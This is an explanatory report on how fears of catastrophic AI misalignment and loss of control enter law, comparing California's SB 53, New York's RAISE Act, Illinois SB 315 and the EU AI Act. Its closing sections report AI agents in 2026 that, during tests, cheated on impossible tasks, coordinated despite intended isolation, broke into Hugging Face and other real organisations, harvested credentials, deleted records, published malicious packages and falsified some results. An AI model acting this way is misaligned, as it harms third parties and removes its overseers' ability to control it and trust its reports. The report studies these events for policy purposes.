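# Catastrophic AI Misalignment as a Ground for Legal Action and Regulation

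## What misalignment is and how a risk becomes a legal claim

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer or user did not intend. The consequences are often small, such as a strange reply or a task done wrong. The graver worry is that a much more capable system could resist correction and cause mass harm. Some American lawmakers, state attorneys general and campaign groups argue for legal intervention before this happens. Their proposals range from a duty to publish safety plans to court orders that would stop the development of new models. Most of these efforts target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union regulates the same companies under its own rules.

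Engineers, campaigners and legislators mean different things by the main terms of this debate, and the differences affect what each side would have to prove.

### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose them, although nobody had intended such messages. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and training can produce behaviour the developer did not intend. Sometimes the goal a developer sets does not properly capture what the developer wants ("goal misspecification"). In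 one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. In other cases, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training ("goal misgeneralisation"). One agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

This definition is very broad because it refers to "society as a whole", so a system could do exactly what its developer wants and still count as misaligned. The narrower sense, which compares a system's behaviour with what its developer or user intended, is easier to use in law because there are usually instructions and design documents to check the behaviour against.

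Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A misaligned system can still be under control, as the chatbot was, because its developer could change it or take it offline. Writers disagree about how much control must be lost before the term applies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies it only when systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no actionable definition in the literature and proposed grades by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers never establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable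 goals and reliably achieve them, and they accept that people can lose control in this sense to AI far below superintelligence. A legislature that adopted their definition would regulate a lot of ordinary software, but if it waited until the test in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* was met, it might be too late to act.

Not every loss of control comes from misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where a system actively undermines the measures that constrain it. It adds that humans could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

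Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, mass injury or very large damage. Existential risk, a narrower and more serious category, is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that people sometimes treat the two as interchangeable in public debate, and suggested sorting crises by magnitude, according to how far a state is able to respond. Any numerical threshold for catastrophe is a choice, and several statutes set their own. In an expert survey that MIT Sloan reported, the definition of a catastrophic outcome included the potential for more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On that definition, the experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% probability of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Those areas cover AI risk in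 general, so the result is not an estimate for misalignment, and a different threshold would have produced a different count.

### Misuse and ordinary malfunction

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts harms by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure against the developer's wishes. An ordinary malfunction, which the paper calls a mistake, has no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper's example is a model that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though the model has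 information that they are false.

The word "knowingly" is hard to apply to a model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use a very expansive notion of knowledge, which includes biases a model has merely absorbed in training. Lawyers also have long experience proving what a person knew but almost none proving what a model knew. The *International AI Safety Report* offers a way around this problem by defining the capabilities relevant to loss of control purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. A statute or complaint written in those terms would leave less to prove. But the report lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside fabricated information and flawed code, so a lawyer who combines one source's terminology with another's account of the risk can end up with the wrong category.

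Whether an injury results from misuse, malfunction or misalignment matters in law because it affects who is at fault and what would help prevent it. In a misuse case, a human wrongdoer stands between the developer and the injury, and the developer can respond by restricting access. A malfunction looks more like a product defect, and Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, especially testing, to deal with most malfunctions. With misalignment, there may be no human wrongdoer to pursue, and testing is less reliable if a model can tell a test from real use.

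Real cases can combine these categories. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) to somewhere outside the developer's control. Writers also mix up the categories. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, opens its case for regulation with an experiment in which researchers spent roughly $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. The paper presents this as a problem of controlling AI, which it is, but a model that obeys a malicious user is an example of misuse and only weak evidence that a model would do harm unasked.

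Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making systems follow human intentions plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an obedient system also obeys bad people. It says a technique could in principle avoid this. Still, a law that only required developers to reduce misalignment might shift part of the danger to misuse.

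### Three legal routes, before harm and after it

A fear of misalignment can enter the law through a statute, an order by a government agency or a lawsuit.

A legislature can pass a statute that creates new duties, based on a general judgement about the future. The leading examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for noncompliance (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). An agency can use only the powers a statute has given it, which may include demanding documents, requiring tests, refusing a licence or ordering a company to stop. In a lawsuit, a private person or an attorney general can ask a court to apply existing law to a particular defendant. They can seek money, an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it) or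 both. In 2026 plaintiffs asked courts for injunctions against frontier development itself.

Statutes and lawsuits can each address harm before or after it occurs. A statute can set up a licensing scheme to prevent harm, or make compensation easier to win afterward. Most lawsuits concern a past injury, but a plaintiff can also request an injunction to prevent a future one. Curl and Rozenshtein classify licensing, testing before release and limits on capabilities as preventive, and incident reporting as more responsive. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has elements of both, since the prospect of paying compensation gives a company a reason to take care before anyone is hurt.

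Prevention is worth more where harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for anyone to respond. But it requires someone to predict the harm, and a rule based on a prediction about a general-purpose technology can easily be too broad. Responding afterwards lets courts and legislators learn from what went wrong, but by then the victims have already been harmed and have to seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain.

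The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Shah and colleagues argue for preparing early, because nobody can wait to observe harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole before deciding how to prevent it. This is a good argument for preparing, but it leaves open what the preparation should be and who may compel it.

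### From risk to restriction: five premises

Whichever route its advocates choose, the argument from the risk of misalignment to a legal restriction needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI systems may act against their developers' intentions and escape correction.
2. The result could be catastrophic.
3. The chance of that result is large enough for the law to count.
4. The proposed measure would reduce that chance.
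5. The body that is to act has the power to do so, and no lighter measure would suffice.

How strong each premise must be depends on the measure it is used to justify. A halt to the development of more capable models requires stronger premises than a disclosure duty, under which a developer publishes its safety plans and reports serious incidents.

A legislator can vote for disclosure while unsure whether advanced systems will ever escape correction. The uncertainty is a reason to ask for the information, and if the fear is groundless, the reports should help to show it. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the present evidence as showing component capabilities, not that current systems can cause full loss of control. That evidence is enough to justify a reporting duty. Someone who wants a halt must also show that these capabilities can combine to cause full loss of control, and that the next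 models are likely to combine them.

Disclosure, such as incident reporting, would be worthwhile even if the worst possible outcome were a long power cut. Halting the development of new models would give up their benefits to medicine, research and education, so only a very grave harm could justify it. A less burdensome measure also needs a smaller probability of harm to justify it. Severity and probability can offset each other to some extent, so a small chance of an enormous disaster may count for as much as a larger chance of a moderate one. But weighing them requires some estimate, and the *International AI Safety Report* says it is difficult to determine when a model would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation.

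The gap between disclosure and a halt is narrower on effectiveness. The weakest point in the case for disclosure is that a published plan makes no model safer until a regulator, an insurer or the company's own staff act on it. A court-ordered halt directly restrains the developer, but the overall danger may hardly fall if its competitors carry on.

The two measures differ most on the last premise. Almost the only measure lighter than disclosure is a voluntary promise. An advocate of a halt must explain why each lighter alternative (disclosure, compulsory testing, limits on particular capabilities, licences) would fail, and must also find a body with the power to order a halt. A person can therefore support SB 53 and oppose a halt without contradiction, and a legislature that has passed a disclosure law has not thereby accepted the case for stopping development.

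### How legal scholars took up the question

Legal scholars took up misalignment late. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) applies Nassim Taleb's idea of a "black swan" to the widespread adoption of unsafe AI. A black swan is an event of extreme impact that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt frames alignment as a principal-agent problem, a concept lawyers already used. A principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, whose interests may differ and whose conduct is hard to supervise, and people rely on AI systems in a similar way. He argues that markets would not correct the problem because developers race each other and do not bear the harms that spread across society. Of his five principles for regulators, the most important for the premises above is that cost-benefit analysis should give greater weight to worst-case outcomes. This lowers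 the probability of catastrophe needed to justify legal intervention, and whether the law should accept a lower probability is open to argument.

Arbel and colleagues went further and called for "systemic" regulation, which would govern AI as a technology, from research and development onwards, rather than one application at a time. Since neither the benefits nor the costs of AI can be known with certainty, they relied on prudence and on "maximin" reasoning, which compares options by their worst outcomes. They named AI that recursively improves itself, open-source AI, and AI with access to a broad array of physical tools as suitable targets for regulation or prohibition. They saw roles for both agencies and courts, and thought litigation could expose dangerous practices and misconduct inside companies. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review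 article, relies more on compensation. It identifies the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages as shortcomings of current law, and proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless.

By 2025 the discussion had reached lawmakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles that state officials could consider when writing legislation on frontier models, and SB 53 became law that September. Stix and colleagues noted that both SB 53 and a bill in Congress, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, by then included loss of control.

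Experts have been more sceptical of the stronger measures. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy about 11 categories of measure. The specialists were not optimistic about most of them, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the three rounds of questions. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. The panel was small, and it answered in January and February 2025, before either state law and before the incidents of 2026. It also rated both feasibility and desirability, so a low score for restrictions may reflect doubt that the federal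 government would adopt them as much as doubt that they would work.

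## How statutes define catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. California wrote the definition first, in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The definition determines which dangers a developer must plan for and affects what it must report. The European Union uses a looser term, "systemic risk", and gives its regulator stronger powers.

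### Where the wording came from

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with limited human oversight in ways that would be a crime if a person did them. A final clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a numerical threshold, doubled the damage threshold to $1 billion and left out the final clause, so a new kind of disaster now has to fit one of the listed categories to count.

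The earlier bill would also have restrained development directly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it required developers to have a full shutdown capability before they began training a covered model. It also required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. The maximum penalty was 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

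SB 53's backers narrowed the bill further in the legislature to meet opposition, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. The last two concessions matter most for misalignment, because its early signs may harm nobody and may appear inside the company.

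### The SB 53 definition, element by element

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's activities will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things listed in the statute. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. The full statute is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

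The statute requires all of these elements together, so a model that evades control but could not plausibly contribute to a disaster of the required size poses no catastrophic risk under the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the size of the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which would make the definition much wider than it is.

The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". For loss of control, foreseeability should be easier to show than materiality, because the Legislature named loss of control in its findings as a concern about advanced systems, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. "Material" could mean likely enough to matter, or important once severity is taken into account, and the law gives no percentage or time period.

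The developer's activities include development, storage, use and deployment. The definition therefore covers a model that escapes from a company's servers during training, and one that only the company's staff use. These activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so the definition can apply even if other people or software also contributed.

The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 51 serious injuries are enough. Property can be intangible, which probably covers destroyed data or stolen digital assets, but a fall in share value does not count. Whether lost business counts is less clear. If a model disabled a payment network for a week, the cost to the economy could pass $1 billion with little damage to anything a court would call property.

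The "single incident" requirement is probably the tightest limit in the definition. The statute does not define where one incident ends and another begins. If a model attacked 30 hospitals in one night, that would presumably count as one incident, but a lawyer could dispute whether the same attacks spread over three months would.

The first of the three kinds of conduct is expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is usually misuse, since someone has to want the help. The second is conduct without meaningful human oversight that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. The third is evading the control of the developer or user.

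This wording doesn't mention misalignment or depend on what the developer intended. An investigator can mostly look at what the model did, but the second category brings back some of the difficulty of proving what a model knew, because murder and theft require a particular state of mind. If a model disables a ventilator and a patient dies, someone has to decide what mental state to attribute to a hypothetical human who did the same thing. A court could infer intent from conduct, as it does with people, or treat the comparison as a loose description of the type of harm. The term "cyberattack" avoids this problem because it doesn't require a comparison with a human criminal.

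The third category comes closest to loss of control. The word "or" makes it quite broad, because an agent that ignores its user's instruction to stop has evaded the user's control even if the developer could still shut it down. The statute doesn't define "control", so whoever applies it must decide how much control people have to lose, a question on which researchers disagree. "Evading" also suggests that the model acts to escape control, which would exclude a system that people simply stop supervising.

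The exclusions cover three sources of risk. The first is information from a model that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. These two exclusions mainly limit claims about misuse and ordinary accidents. The third is lawful activity of the federal government. It could matter for misalignment if a military or intelligence agency lost control of a model, because the developer could argue that the risk came from the government's lawful use.

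### Critical safety incidents and what developers must do

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category separate from catastrophic risk. These include unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough for a loss-of-control incident, so the threshold is far lower than the one for catastrophic risk.

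Only one kind of incident requires no injury or damage. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The behaviour does not count if it appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This provision is the closest in the statute to what alignment researchers worry about, but someone must still show both the deception and the increased risk it caused.

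Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The office will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, starting in January 2027.

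Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have broader duties. They must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the internal use of models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any involvement by outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report with basic facts about the model.

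According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe a particular standard. A company can therefore choose a strict or lenient threshold for dangerous capabilities. Once it has published its safety framework, violating it can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue cutoff. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large developers, even though smaller ones must also report incidents.

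The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. A safety researcher could therefore give the Attorney General information that the company has no duty to report as an incident.

### New York, Illinois and the spread of audits

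New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled on SB 53.

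The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, with the same exclusions and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can consider additional reporting requirements. California gave no agency a comparable power. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, and the statute calls for recommendations about which models and companies are covered, not what counts as a catastrophe.

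Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to require independent annual audits of large AI developers. The Act again copies the California definition and has the same penalties as New York's law. The Act and its 72-hour reporting rule take effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

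The Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents. This is an improvement on a published promise that nobody checks, but the audit assesses compliance with the statute, including the quality of internal controls. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its framework perfectly even if the framework was too weak to contain a misaligned model.

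Newsom approved SB 813, which concerns "independent verification organizations", on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, written before the final amendments, describes these organizations as a kind of super-auditor that can assess whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) explains that an earlier version of the bill applied its minimum standards to audits carried out under any state statute. Unlike Illinois law, California's SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

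### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a number of deaths or a sum of money. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products and services built on the model. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

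Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Mitigation is therefore a direct legal duty, whereas in the three American states a developer's duty to reduce risk comes mostly from the framework it wrote.

The Act's main text does not name misalignment, although recital 110 in its preamble mentions unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company can rely on it to show compliance. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct,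 modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes. This wording is much closer to the way researchers talk than anything in SB 53.

Signatories to the Code also commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it meets criteria for acceptable systemic risk. Each company sets its own criteria, so it has some room to be lenient.

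| Law | Harm threshold | Treatment of misalignment | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Not named; covers a model "evading the control" of its developer or user | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
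| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Same, but report within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act | No number; significant impact on the EU market | The Code of Practice names loss of control and lists misalignment as a cause | Assess and mitigate systemic risk; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

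The start date for SB 53 is from Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), which gives it for most of the law's provisions.

### Three cases that test the definition

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone asking it to, and nobody is hurt. This is roughly what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agent's conduct looks like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and perhaps like evasion of control. If a similar attack could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage, the risk counts as catastrophic, and the developer must address it under its framework.

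But the developer may have no incident to report, since no one has died or been injured and the damage is far below the catastrophic threshold. The remaining possible ground is deception of the developer, which might cover an agent that hid its activity from the company's monitoring. It probably would not cover an agent that openly used an unguarded network connection. Deceiving the victim doesn't count, because the statute covers only deception "against the frontier developer". If the intrusion took place during a test of hacking ability, the exception for evaluations should not excuse the developer, since the test was not designed to elicit deception. The developer would still have to disclose the deception in its report, but could argue that it did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

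The New York and Illinois laws use the same wording and would lead to the same result, but their reporting deadlines are shorter. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because its definition of a safety incident included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. The American laws' narrower reporting requirements are a weakness, because near misses are among the most useful evidence available before a disaster.

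The definition covers a gradual transfer of power even less well. Companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI systems over 20 years, until people can no longer take back control. There might be no single incident, no deaths and no property damage, and the systems need not have evaded anyone's control, because people gave it up voluntarily. SB 53 would apply only if some event along the way, such as the collapse of a power grid, met the definition on its own.

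The EU definition fits this case better because it includes harm to society as a whole and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. But the Code's description of loss of control concerns people's ability to direct or shut down a model, and in this scenario each model might remain easy to shut down even though society could not do without all of them. A regulator would also have to connect the harm to the advanced capabilities of particular models, which is hard if the harm came from thousands of ordinary business decisions.

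It is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would count as a "material" risk. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, roughly 157 times as many as if the statute's minimum of 51 deaths were certain to happen. Judged by expected deaths, the risk should count, but a one-in-a-million chance might be too small to be "material" in the ordinary sense of the word.

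In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about misleading statements to investors, the US Supreme Court judged whether an uncertain event was material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. If a California court borrowed that approach, a tiny chance of extinction could qualify as a catastrophic risk, but the court could instead decide that a safety statute requires a more substantial probability. Anyone relying on an estimate of that chance would also have to defend the risk as foreseeable and say whether the estimate covered one training run, one year or the whole future of the technology.

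Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would help someone arguing the one-in-a-million case. They add that "combination" is ambiguous and that EU institutions have given no specific method for calculating it. Their analysis mostly concerns the classification of AI systems by use, but the lack of a method affects frontier models too. They warn that companies that choose their own method may engage in "risk hacking", adjusting the measurement to get a lower classification. SB 53 could have a similar problem, since large developers define their own thresholds. Even if the extinction risk were found to be material, the developer would mostly have to assess it and explain its response.

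### Whether an official can stop training or release

SB 53 does not let any California official halt a training run or block a release on the ground that a model is too dangerous. Under the statute, the Attorney General can seek only money penalties, even if a company's framework promised to pause at a certain level of risk and the company carried on. SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It leaves remedies under other laws intact, and plaintiffs have since cited it as a statement of public policy in a lawsuit that seeks a halt. It does not apply where federal law preempts it.

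New York and Illinois have a requirement that looks more like a licence. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's identity, offices, major owners and contacts. Neither law requires the agency to approve the model or gives it safety grounds to reject a complete statement. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owes. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more information, but that power is much narrower than a power to refuse permission.

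The European Commission has the strongest power of the four authorities. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that does not comply. It can also ask for measures to reduce risk if its evaluation of a model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can therefore act against a released model before a catastrophe happens.

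The Commission's power to stop training is more doubtful. A request for risk reduction might in principle include a pause, since Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from development. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a model in California and kept it for internal use there could probably avoid the Commission's authority altogether. SB 53 would apply to that model, but the developer's main duties would be to follow its own framework and send the state a confidential summary of the risks.

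## What present evidence shows about loss of control

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether AI systems could escape human control: real incidents, controlled experiments, developers' assessments of their own models, and experts' estimates of probability. An incident proves that something can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens or how bad the next one could be. An experiment can isolate a cause, provided the conditions resemble real use. Developers have information about their models that outsiders lack, but they also have a commercial interest in what their assessments conclude. Nobody can yet check experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe against results.

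### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software when the AI agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

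California sued OpenAI in November over a breach that injured nobody. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that the complaint alleges about 17,600 attack actions over two and a half days, followed by two weeks of work for Hugging Face's security team.

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack.

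The agents' motive was to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. Neither account describes agents trying to damage Hugging Face or permanently escape OpenAI. The scorer did not check the agents' methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

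The agents' goal was only to pass an exam, an ordinary goal that was still enough to produce a serious intrusion. Alignment researchers have long argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire access and resources, because these help with most goals. OpenAI found something like this in July, when some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

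Wijk and colleagues report that of 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. The agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, which is close to the "knowing" harm in Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment. A lawyer would still have to argue about whether a model's written reasoning proves knowledge, but could now draw on about 1,300 transcripts.

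Whether the breach was a loss of control depends on the definition. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel applies the term when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The breach met that definition for a while. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until July 19, so it could not have stopped the agents during the attack. The breach does not meet the stricter definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, because OpenAI began stopping the test runs the day it saw the problem.

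Some of the failure was ordinary bad management. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. This supports incident reporting more than it supports a halt, because OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had acted on the signs in May.

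OpenAI also claims in its technical report on the breach that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If OpenAI is right, the breach is weak evidence about ChatGPT. But the danger arose inside the company, with an unreleased model and reduced safeguards, and the guardrails were not in use there. The state laws also give officials the least information about this kind of internal use.

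The cause is only partly known. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that tasks the models could not solve were a large part of the problem. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar view from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who thinks that automated graders failed to notice successful cheating and so rewarded it. If so, the July behaviour had a specific cause that a developer could fix, although a better grader might just teach the next model to cheat less visibly.

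Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified some of the recorded results, though only in small trials. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a short summary of the investigation that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the events, because METR had no access to the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either.

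### Other incidents, and the difficulty of counting them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three intrusions into real organisations on July 30 and a fourth incident on September 9. All four, summarised by Hindustan Times, happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models had internet access by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts and then stopped. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed.

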